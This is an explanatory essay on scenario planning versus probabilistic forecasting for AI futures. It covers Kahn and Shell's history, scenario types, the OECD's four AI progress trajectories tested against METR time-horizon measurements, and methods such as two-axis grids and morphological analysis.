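# Scenario planning for AI futures: contrasting hypotheses, expert foresight and the comparison with probabilistic forecasting

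## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold from stated assumptions. Military planners in the United States began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Governments and research groups now use it to think about artificial intelligence (AI). The main alternative is the probabilistic forecast, a statement of how likely a precisely defined event is by a given date. The two methods can give very different answers to the same question, such as how long a piece of work an AI system will be able to finish on its own in 2030.

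In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked its standing panel of AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public a version of that question. It asked when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 among the public.

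The time horizon in the question is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system's horizon at 80% is shorter than its horizon at 50% because it fails more often on long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR maintains the measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals whose working times set the scale have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that a two-hour task is one that a new hire with no background knowledge of the project could do in two hours. The measurement is imprecise for the strongest systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the upper bound for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the central estimate, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

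The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives an example of a scenario in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). In this scenario, called "Progress Continues", AI systems in 2030 can do many kinds of professional computer work that would take a person a month. People set the goals and limits, and the systems work quite independently within those limits, including when dealing with anyone else involved. They are still poor at learning as they go and at coping with complicated real-world settings. The paper assigns no probability to this scenario, and it also describes another in which progress has stalled by 2030 and AI still needs a lot of human help with tasks measured in hours.

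Events can quickly show the panel's answer to be wrong. The institute also asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. All three groups gave medians between three and four hours, up from a measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. More than seven months of the year remained, so the panel's numbers already looked low. This check was possible only because the institute had fixed the measure, the success rate and the date in advance. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, argue that for a forecast to be useful, its target usually has to be well specified and open to unambiguous checking.

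Nobody can score "Progress Continues" in the same way, because nobody predicted that it would happen. It covers matters that the eight-hour question leaves out, such as who supervises the systems and what they still do badly. A labour ministry would probably want to know those things before asking about the date. But a reader who finishes the scenario still doesn't know how likely it is.

Scenarios usually come in sets, with each scenario built to differ from the others on the questions that matter most. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for instance, has five, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Scenarios within each group differ on other uncertainties. Some scenarios describe only a state of affairs at the end date, as the OECD's largely do. A narrative scenario is a sequence of dated events with actors and causes. It need not be long or written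 by specialists. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) had 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union each write a story of about 300 words, with a setting, characters and a plot. The stories were about how AI that generates text and images could harm the news five years on.

The key term in this literature is "plausible", which means only that present evidence does not rule a scenario out. Four scenarios that exclude one another can all be plausible, but at most one can be more likely than not, because their probabilities add up to at most 100%. Hobbs and colleagues can therefore say without contradiction that it is plausible that AI will plateau at roughly the capabilities of late 2025 and also plausible that it will broadly surpass humans by 2030. Nothing in the paper supports giving each of its four scenarios a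 one-in-four chance, though a reader who sees them side by side can easily do so.

### From nuclear war to the oil price

Herman Kahn, a strategist who joined the RAND Corporation in 1947, made the scenario a working tool of American defence planning. He studied nuclear war at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, so he had no record from which to estimate how one would start, spread or end, and he invented hypothetical wars instead. FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts how he worked through such wars in detail in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), estimating casualties and describing how ordinary survivors would live and rebuild.

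Kahn left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. His defence of the method appears in the institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, which describes a scenario as a hypothetical chain of events, told in some detail, that could plausibly lead to the situation under study. He thought that writing one forced analysts to deal with particulars they would otherwise skip, and let them see how political, military and psychological factors interact. It also supplied what he called artificial "case histories" where real ones were scarce.

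Critics objected that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead their users. Kahn replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that critics could hardly know how far it was from a reality that had not happened yet. This is a fair answer to the charge of inaccuracy but a weaker one to the charge of misleading people. A vivid invented case can shape expectations even if its author did not mean it as a prediction, and Kahn himself conceded that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out. He valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most plausible or probable course of events, because events regularly unfold in ways that observers would have dismissed beforehand.

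Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in a business. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how the first attempt failed. His team took two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's oil policy, and combined two possible outcomes for each into four scenarios. Managers couldn't use them, because each scenario called for a different strategy and the exercise gave no basis for choosing among them.

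Wack then separated what was still open from what was already settled but not yet felt. For example, he said, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the floodwater will reach Rishikesh in about two days and Benares several days later. The oil market of the early 1970s was similar. Demand for imported oil was climbing steeply, and no exporting country had both ample reserves and a good use for much more income. Saudi Arabia had the oil, but past a certain point it would do better to leave it in the ground. Wack's team concluded that producers would hold back output and prices would jump, though the date and size of the jump remained uncertain.

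In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second described what would have to be true for business to go on as usual, and was meant to make it hard to keep believing that it would. One scenario in this second family required three miracles. Oil companies would have to find very large reserves in every promising region, although Shell's exploration staff gave each region only a 30% chance and thought success in all of them very unlikely. Producers would have to run down their reserves for money they could not use. And there could be no war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity to cover it.

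Shell's management was ready for the oil embargo of autumn 1973, though not for its timing, and the reputation of corporate scenario planning rests largely on this episode. Wack's own account is more modest than the legend. He writes that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard. He concluded that managers decide using a mental picture of how their world works, and that a scenario has no effect unless it changes that picture, however accurate it proves. From then on he aimed to change the picture rather than to produce a well-made document.

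He also complained that forecasts are usually right, because most years resemble the year before, and that people therefore trust them until they fail. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Wack was writing about his own work twelve years later, and one oil shock is a small sample. Scenarios and forecasts are also less distinct than he suggests. By 1973 his team had stopped treating the price rise as one possibility among several and "knew it would happen", which is a forecast with a probability close to one and no date. According to a 2013 history of Shell's planners in Harvard Business Review, their practice was never really about predicting the future. That seems right as a description of what the planners were trying to do for managers, but the scenarios persuaded as far as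 they did because they contained a good prediction.

### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

Since Shell, people have used the word "scenario" for so many things that several researchers have tried to sort them. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) provides the most useful classification here, based on what the user wants to know. A predictive scenario answers the question "What will happen?", an explorative scenario "What can happen?", and a normative scenario "How can a specific target be reached?" FoAM, a research and arts network, lists two varieties of each in its notes on the method. Predictive scenarios are either plain forecasts or what-if studies. Explorative scenarios follow either forces beyond the user's control or the consequences of strategies the user might choose. Normative scenarios reach the target either while preserving existing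 structures or by transforming them.

AI supplies an example of each kind.

- **Predictive:** *AI 2027* is a dated story that a small research group offered as its best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive, with the probability ranges of the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) published alongside it.
- **Explorative:** the OECD's four trajectories run from a stall in AI progress to an acceleration, and the paper presents them as possibilities for governments to consider.
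- **Normative:** in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and offered as "a recommendation, not a prediction", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have rejected a definition of scenarios that includes predictions, but say they adopted it because many practitioners use the word that way. The wide definition is useful because it shows which criticisms are fair for each kind of scenario. If superhuman AI arrives much later than 2027, that counts against *AI 2027* as a best guess. A critic of the OECD set has to show that one of its four futures was never possible or that an important one is missing. A critic of a plan can question whether the steps would lead to the goal and whether anyone could be brought to take them.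 Kahn allowed normative scenarios some latitude on that last point. In the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, he wrote that connecting the present to a desired goal may take relatively implausible steps, and that these are justified if they direct attention to something unlikely but very important.

Real documents mix predictions with recommendations. *AI 2040* recommends a delay based on its prediction that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive government action. Whether a reader accepts that date does not settle whether they will find the plan useful or hopeless.

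### Why AI attracts the method

Experts on AI have unusually large disagreements, and more information has not resolved them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured the disagreement on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. It split the total variation in expert forecasts into each expert's uncertainty about their own answer and the differences between experts, and each accounted for roughly half. A panel median therefore hides disagreement about as large as the uncertainty that any single member expresses.

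Differing definitions explain some of this disagreement, but not all of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, was 2116. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timing and risk.

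A set of scenarios can present such views separately, each with its reasoning, whereas an average would merge them. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) complains that surveys reveal what experts think but not why. This criticism is weaker now that Murphy and colleagues have also collected and analysed 1.7 million words of explanation from their panel. However, explanations gathered question by question still do not show how one development would lead to the next.

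Scenarios also appeal where probabilities are hard to justify, which is what drew Kahn to them. Forecasters earn trust when their probabilities are checked against many outcomes. It should rain, for example, on about 30% of the days to which a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain. Statisticians call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. AI that can do most human work would arrive only once, so there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Kahn thought an observer could work out reasonable odds for fair dice or a horse race. In unexplored territory, however, the observer may not know how many dice there are or what counts as winning, and Kahn thought a probability stated there describes little more than the state of mind of the person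 who states it.

Some developments in AI can be forecast from past trends, however. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. They could do this because chess had an agreed measure and thirty years of data. Time horizons now give forecasters a similar, though shorter and noisier, series for software work, so the eight-hour question was a reasonable one to ask a panel. Forecasters have no such series for how the US and Chinese governments would behave if superintelligence seemed a year away.

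## Scenarios as hypotheses about the pace of AI progress

Evidence can count against some scenarios even though nobody offers them as predictions. These scenarios rest on a development hypothesis, a claim about how AI progress works or will go. The claim must name a cause with consequences that a reader can work out, at least one of which could visibly fail to happen. For example, "Progress will stop because bigger models no longer perform better" implies that the next much larger model will score about the same as the last one, so a big jump in scores would count against it. "AI may improve quickly or slowly, depending on many factors" does not qualify, because every outcome fits it.

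The OECD paper contains four hypotheses about the pace of AI progress. The OECD notes that the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Hobbs and colleagues drew on published research, interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and evidence available up to October 2025. They describe each scenario using nine scales of AI ability, covering areas from language and creativity to physical manipulation. A score of 5 means roughly human level, and the best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale.

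### The OECD's four hypotheses

In "Progress Stalls", the existing ways of building AI reach fundamental limits soon after 2025. Larger models and more training in step-by-step reasoning stop producing gains, or developers run short of computing power, data or money. Nobody invents anything as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The best systems of 2030 therefore closely resemble those of 2025. The historical analogue is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

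OpenAI's GPT-4.5 looked like a possible sign of such a limit. The company marketed it as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, yet users who compared answers did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. But Hobbs and colleagues also report that GPT-4.5 did substantially better on a range of benchmarks. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so some further improvement was likely even if bigger models disappointed.

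"Progress Slows" assumes diminishing returns instead of a hard limit. In this scenario, researchers have already made the easy discoveries, each further gain costs more, and investors become less willing to pay for it. Antibiotics followed this pattern. Researchers found many new ones between the 1940s and the 1960s and far fewer afterwards, once the existing search methods had turned up the easy finds. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the computing power of the one before, and few companies can afford to repeat that step many times. But analysts expected the five highest-spending US companies to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, which suggests the companies still expected good returns. Some of that money pays for running models for customers, though, so it is weaker evidence that training bigger ones is worthwhile.

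"Progress Continues" assumes that the existing causes of progress, more computing power and a steady supply of inventions, keep producing gains, much as chip makers doubled computing power about every two years for five decades. The main argument for it is that computing power can still grow. Training a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 looks feasible by 2030, although it might draw six gigawatts, when all US data centres together use about 20. The main argument against it is that current systems learn little after release, lose track during long tasks and struggle with unfamiliar problems, and continuing the same approach may not fix these weaknesses.

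"Progress Accelerates" adds a feedback loop, in which AI systems help to build their successors while scaling and new breakthroughs continue. The analogue is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. When the paper appeared, the evidence for the loop was mixed. In one set of randomised trials, software developers with AI assistants finished tasks at a 26% higher rate, and in another trial they took 30% less time. A third study found that experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. Faster coding might also not speed up research much if developers lack the computing power to run more experiments, or if good ideas become harder to find.

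The analogues show that each of these patterns has occurred somewhere, but they can't show which one AI will follow. In 1950, aircraft speed would have looked like a good example of continuing progress, but drag later limited it. Nobody has identified an equivalent limit for AI.

Each scenario also allows several causes, which is a more serious problem for testing. "Progress Stalls" could result from a technical limit, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy. Hobbs and colleagues add that a technical stall could coincide with high investment. Neither a boom nor a bust in AI spending would therefore count against the scenario. Because the scenario covers several hypotheses with the same outcome, a test has to pick one of them, such as the claim that reasoning skills trained on mathematics and code will not carry over to other work.

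### Changing one assumption

Eight variants, two for each scenario, are each closer to a single hypothesis. "Forgetful AI" keeps the rapid gains of "Progress Continues" but assumes that memory and learning barely improve. In this variant, developers try giving models more text at once, databases of key facts and frequent retraining, but none of these comes close to how people learn skills as they go. The score for knowledge, learning and memory is therefore 3 instead of 4.

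As a result, social interaction also drops from 3 to 2, because dealing with people depends on remembering them, and problem solving drops from 4 to 3, because harder problems depend on remembering their context. The remaining scores, including language, creativity and vision, stay the same. Under this variant, AI systems would handle long tasks well but tend to fail whenever a task required them to retain something that was not in their training data. An employer could check an AI system for this in much the same way as a new member of staff.

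"Digital-Only AI" changes a different assumption in the same scenario. Progress on physical tasks falls even further behind progress on mental ones, so vision drops to 3 and the two robotics scores drop to 2. In "Simple AI Agents", a variant of "Progress Stalls", general progress stops but developers still teach existing models to monitor their own work, which makes them reliable enough for simple errands on a computer. A government could care more about this difference than about the one between two of the main scenarios, because these agents could take over some office work even if general progress had stopped.

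### From 137 minutes to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues also attach numbers to the four scenarios, using the 50% time horizon for software tasks. They start from METR's result of 137 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper's text gives this figure as 217 minutes in one place, but its table has 137, and only 137 reproduces its results. The 217 may come from misreading a time written in hours and minutes, such as the "2h17m" that tdo (2025) gives for METR's result in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform*.

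In "Progress Stalls", the horizon doubles once and stays there. In the other three scenarios, the first doubling takes seven months. Later doublings also take seven months each in "Progress Continues", but each takes 30% longer than the one before in "Progress Slows" and 10% less time in "Progress Accelerates". If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take 7 × (*rⁿ* − 1)/(*r* − 1) months, where *r* is 1.3 for slowing and 0.9 for accelerating progress. Mid-2030 is 56 months after a start in about November 2025, which leaves time for eight doublings at a constant pace. These multiply the starting horizon of 137 minutes by 256, giving a little over 24 days.

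| Scenario | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Progress Slows | 6.7 hours | 14.5 hours | 26 hours | 57 hours (just over 2 days) |
| Progress Continues | 7.5 hours | 25 hours | 81 hours | 585 hours (24 days) |
| Progress Accelerates | 7.9 hours | 36 hours | 265 hours | over a month |

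The figures for mid-2030 match those in the paper, which rounds them to 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month. The paper uses 24-hour days, but a time horizon counts hours of work. At 40 hours a week, 585 hours is more than 14 weeks of work. The time horizon calculated for "Progress Continues" is therefore much longer than the scenario's own description, in which AI handles projects that take a person roughly a month.

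On the accelerating path, doubling times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in the autumn of 2031. Taken literally, it already gives a horizon of about ten years by mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues stop at a horizon of one month because they think the measure is no longer a useful guide beyond that point.

### Which evidence can tell the scenarios apart

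After twelve months, the slowing and accelerating paths differ by less than 20%, but by mid-2030 the slowing path gives a time horizon of about two days and the accelerating path gives more than a month. Measurement error is much larger than the early difference. When METR revised its set of test tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

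Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, illustrated this with a fever in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause one. Similarly, a rise in AI horizons to about seven hours would have been good evidence against an immediate stall but almost no evidence about which of the other three scenarios was right.

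The strength of such evidence is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose that errors in the time horizon are about as likely to double the true value as to halve it, and are as large as METR's upper margin for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests. A reading exactly on the accelerating path after 12 months would be only about 1.1 times as likely under "Progress Accelerates" as under "Progress Slows". After 24 months, such a reading would be about ten times as likely. A government could therefore learn quite a lot about which future it was in from one such reading in the second year, but very little from one in the first.

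Heuer turned the idea into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each reasonable hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, judges how well each item fits each hypothesis, and sets aside items that fit all of them equally well. In a comparison of the four OECD scenarios, for instance, the analyst would set aside high spending on data centres, because all four allow for it. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and writes down future events that would change it. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from settling on an answer early and collecting support for it, since the same evidence often supports other answers too.

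The procedure has done less well in experiments than its popularity in intelligence agencies would suggest. Lehner and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), found that it reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief, but only among participants without professional experience of intelligence analysis. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who had just learned the technique were better than untrained colleagues at judging which information was useful, but gave slightly less accurate probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. Their evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent.

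These were small studies of artificial problems, but they are a good reason not to trust a conclusion merely because it came from such a table. One weakness is that an analyst who mainly counts the evidence against each hypothesis can give a weak objection the same weight as a strong one. The idea of diagnostic evidence does not depend on the table, since it follows from the rules of probability. Mandel and colleagues also found that a simple procedure worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

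### A year of measurements

In November 2026, about twelve months after the start of the OECD paths, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. All four OECD paths are far lower at that date, and even the accelerating one has reached only 7.9 hours. Its doubling time does not fall to 3.6 months until the second half of 2028.

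The comparison is not exact because METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January. If all the paths started from the revised figure for GPT-5, the three rising ones would reach between about 10 and 12 hours after a year, still less than half of 27 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update changed the set again, adding tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The longer tasks matter because the old set had too few to measure the best models well. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to tell real acceleration from a statistical artefact.

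METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in its estimates of how long people take to do each task. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the ratio between their horizons unchanged. The recalculation did not test whether more capable people set the times for METR's harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

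For software work, these results refute "Progress Stalls" as the OECD paper describes it. The systems of 2026 are already so much more capable than those of 2025 that the best systems of 2030 cannot closely resemble the 2025 ones, unless developers somehow lose what they have. Even before the OECD published the paper in February 2026, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks, just above the 274 minutes at which the stalled path levels off. The interval for that measurement ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it was weak evidence on its own.

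"Progress Slows" also looks doubtful. To reach only 57 hours by mid-2030, the horizon could double only about once more in three and a half years, which would be a near halt rather than a gradual slowdown. At the pace METR reported, it would pass the 585 hours of "Progress Continues" by the spring of 2028.

It is harder to say whether progress has accelerated, because the answer depends on the period used for comparison. The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon and measured its growth since 2019. They already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. For models released since the start of 2024, the doubling time was 109 days (about 3.6 months) on METR's original tasks and 89 days on the January 2026 tasks. Progress in 2026 therefore looks much faster than the average since 2019, but similar to the pace of 2024 and 2025. The research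 group Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on several measures and linked it to the first reasoning models in 2024. The "Progress Continues" path was probably too low from the start because it used the average since 2019.

METR's horizon also covers only part of what the OECD scenarios describe. It comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are the easiest kind for developers to train models on. Results were weaker on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

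Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests they succeed half the time only on tasks of a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs, and that the gap is widening. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had earlier given reasons to expect such a gap. For example, very few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with others. These objections weaken any conclusion about AI in general, but they do not make the OECD's paths for software tasks more defensible, because those paths use METR's measure.

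Evidence about why progress is fast tests "Progress Accelerates" better than another point on the curve does, because a horizon can grow quickly for many reasons and the scenario relies partly on AI helping to build better AI. METR studied this directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

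Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and it attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

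This comparison starts in 2024, so it avoids the problem of the older, slower average, and it is the best public evidence for the feedback loop. But METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

### How to save a scenario from the evidence

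A failed prediction never shows by itself which assumption was wrong, because every prediction also depends on side assumptions about instruments, timing and other influences. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be and found Neptune there in 1846. They later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged such attempts to save a theory by whether they lead to new predictions that come true or only explain away the failure.

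At OpenAI, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This is evidence against the reasonable suggestion that the benchmarks are misleading and AI is no better at real work, because success rates on real tasks should then have stayed flat. The increase is consistent with Naam's weaker claim that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmarks.

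Another way to defend the scenario is to move the plateau to a later date. Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility that AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. This may well happen, but it is a different scenario, because AI in 2030 would be as capable as AI in 2027 rather than AI in 2025. A labour ministry that had prepared for the original scenario would be badly unprepared for this one. And if the date is moved whenever progress continues, no measurement can count against the scenario.

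The faster scenarios are just as easy to protect from contrary evidence. In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". The scenario would come about in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%. If it had not come about by 2030, a believer could therefore defend it by choosing a smaller figure. The list of causes also protects the scenario, because a breakthrough by human scientists could produce the same future even if AI turned out to contribute little to research.

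The best protection against this is to decide in advance what would count as failure, as Heuer recommended in the last step of his procedure. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would grow to 54 hours by June 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 104 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Someone who expects progress to slow could commit now to a figure below 54 hours, and someone who expects it to accelerate could commit to one above 104. To keep the results comparable, METR would have to keep its November tasks until then or retest the older models on any new ones.

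## How experts choose which futures to contrast

A government planning for 2030 needs to know how fast AI will improve, who will own the best systems, how safe they will be, what will happen to jobs, and whether the United States and China will cooperate. Ten such questions with two possible answers each give 1,024 futures, but a busy official will read about perhaps five. Someone has to pick those five, and the choice limits what readers can prepare for.

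Experts usually start by listing critical uncertainties, factors that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. Some very important factors are too predictable to list. In every scenario of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), written for UK officials, the best models keep improving for the next few years and a few companies stay at or near the front, because the Office thought both fairly certain. The Office did list how far the models would improve by 2030, which it considered uncertain enough to include.

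### What a two-axis grid shows and hides

In the simplest method, planners choose two critical uncertainties, pick two opposite outcomes for each, and draw the uncertainties as crossing axes. This gives four boxes, each with one scenario. Wack's unsuccessful first attempt at Shell had this form. Planners still use grids because readers can take in four boxes at a glance.

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents AI futures to policymakers along two axes. The first is the speed of progress, which is fast if AI takes over much of AI research and this leads to autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if progress levels off and developers turn to narrower products. The second is concentration, with either one dominant developer or several competing ones. The study's five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms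 Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

Sorting the ten endings into four categories loses some detail, as Plateau shows. In this story, progress has levelled off by early 2027, and a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the run disappoints and AI shares collapse, but people keep their cheap, useful tools and have time to adapt.

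In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a comparable model with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. Outsiders break its safeguards in December 2027, and automated hacking soon overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Both endings belong to a gradual, decentralised future, so they would fall in the same box. A security ministry would want to tell them apart, so it would need a third factor, whether the safeguards against misuse hold.

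A grid also misleads when its axes are correlated, as speed and concentration may well be. The UK Government expects that very capable AI would probably come from large technology companies with vast data and computing power, which would give them more control over access. Suppose fast and gradual progress are equally likely, 80% of fast futures are centralised, and 80% of gradual ones are decentralised. Two boxes then have a 40% chance each and the other two have 10% each. If the axes were unrelated, all four would have 25%. The grid looks the same in both cases, so a reader who gives each box equal time could spend half of it on two futures with a combined chance of 20%.

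The grid also doesn't show why the axes move together. If fast progress causes concentration, breaking up the leading company may do little to slow AI down. But if concentration causes fast progress, because one company can pool the chips, a breakup could slow AI a lot. A competition authority would need to know which of these is true.

The textbook remedy is to choose independent axes. The UK Government asks for this in its glossary, but its evidence annex lists ways each of its own uncertainties affects several others. Almost everything about AI depends partly on how capable it becomes, so the axes probably can't be fully independent.

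The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from more than the two factors on the grid. It began with 25 and removed those that mostly act through other factors or follow from them. It dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan from the list because a blockade would matter mainly through the supply of chips and the risk of an arms race. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how well AI systems work on their own. Nine factors remained, each worded as a statement that will turn out to be true or false. Two examples are that AI agents can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold, and that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

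### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations reduced these using morphological analysis, which can handle more than two dimensions. The analyst lists the possible states of each factor, forms every combination, and removes those whose states cannot occur together. Checking pairs first saves work, because there are only 144 pairs of states and one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it.

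The UK's Government Office for Science had already used the method, in a hurry, to prepare for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government, through workshops and several rounds of review. They and the Office's staff first listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five:

- capability
- ownership, access and constraints
- safety
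- level and distribution of use
- geopolitical context

The staff then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five uncertainties. For capability, the low outcome was AI in 2030 that only responds to requests, under human oversight. The high outcome was AI that sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world without human input. The Government Office for Science called this split unrealistic, but needed it to limit the number of combinations, and put the detail back later. The five uncertainties gave 32 combinations. A consistency check reduced these to 13, and a vote by the experts helped pick the final five scenarios.

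Two uncertainties from the 2026 version of the UK set show how the check works. Adoption is how widely and deeply people and businesses use AI, and labour displacement is how far AI replaces workers.

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Low displacement** | Possible: few firms rely on AI and few jobs go | Possible: firms use AI to produce more with the same staff |
| **High displacement** | Struck out: AI cannot replace workers across the economy in firms that hardly use it | Possible: firms use AI to do most of the work of their staff |

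High job displacement requires high AI adoption, so the only combination to rule out is low adoption with high displacement. High adoption with low displacement remains possible. Even the excluded combination is impossible only if "high displacement" means losses across the whole economy. The UK Government notes that uneven adoption could still cause significant job losses, for example if a few large sectors automated quickly.

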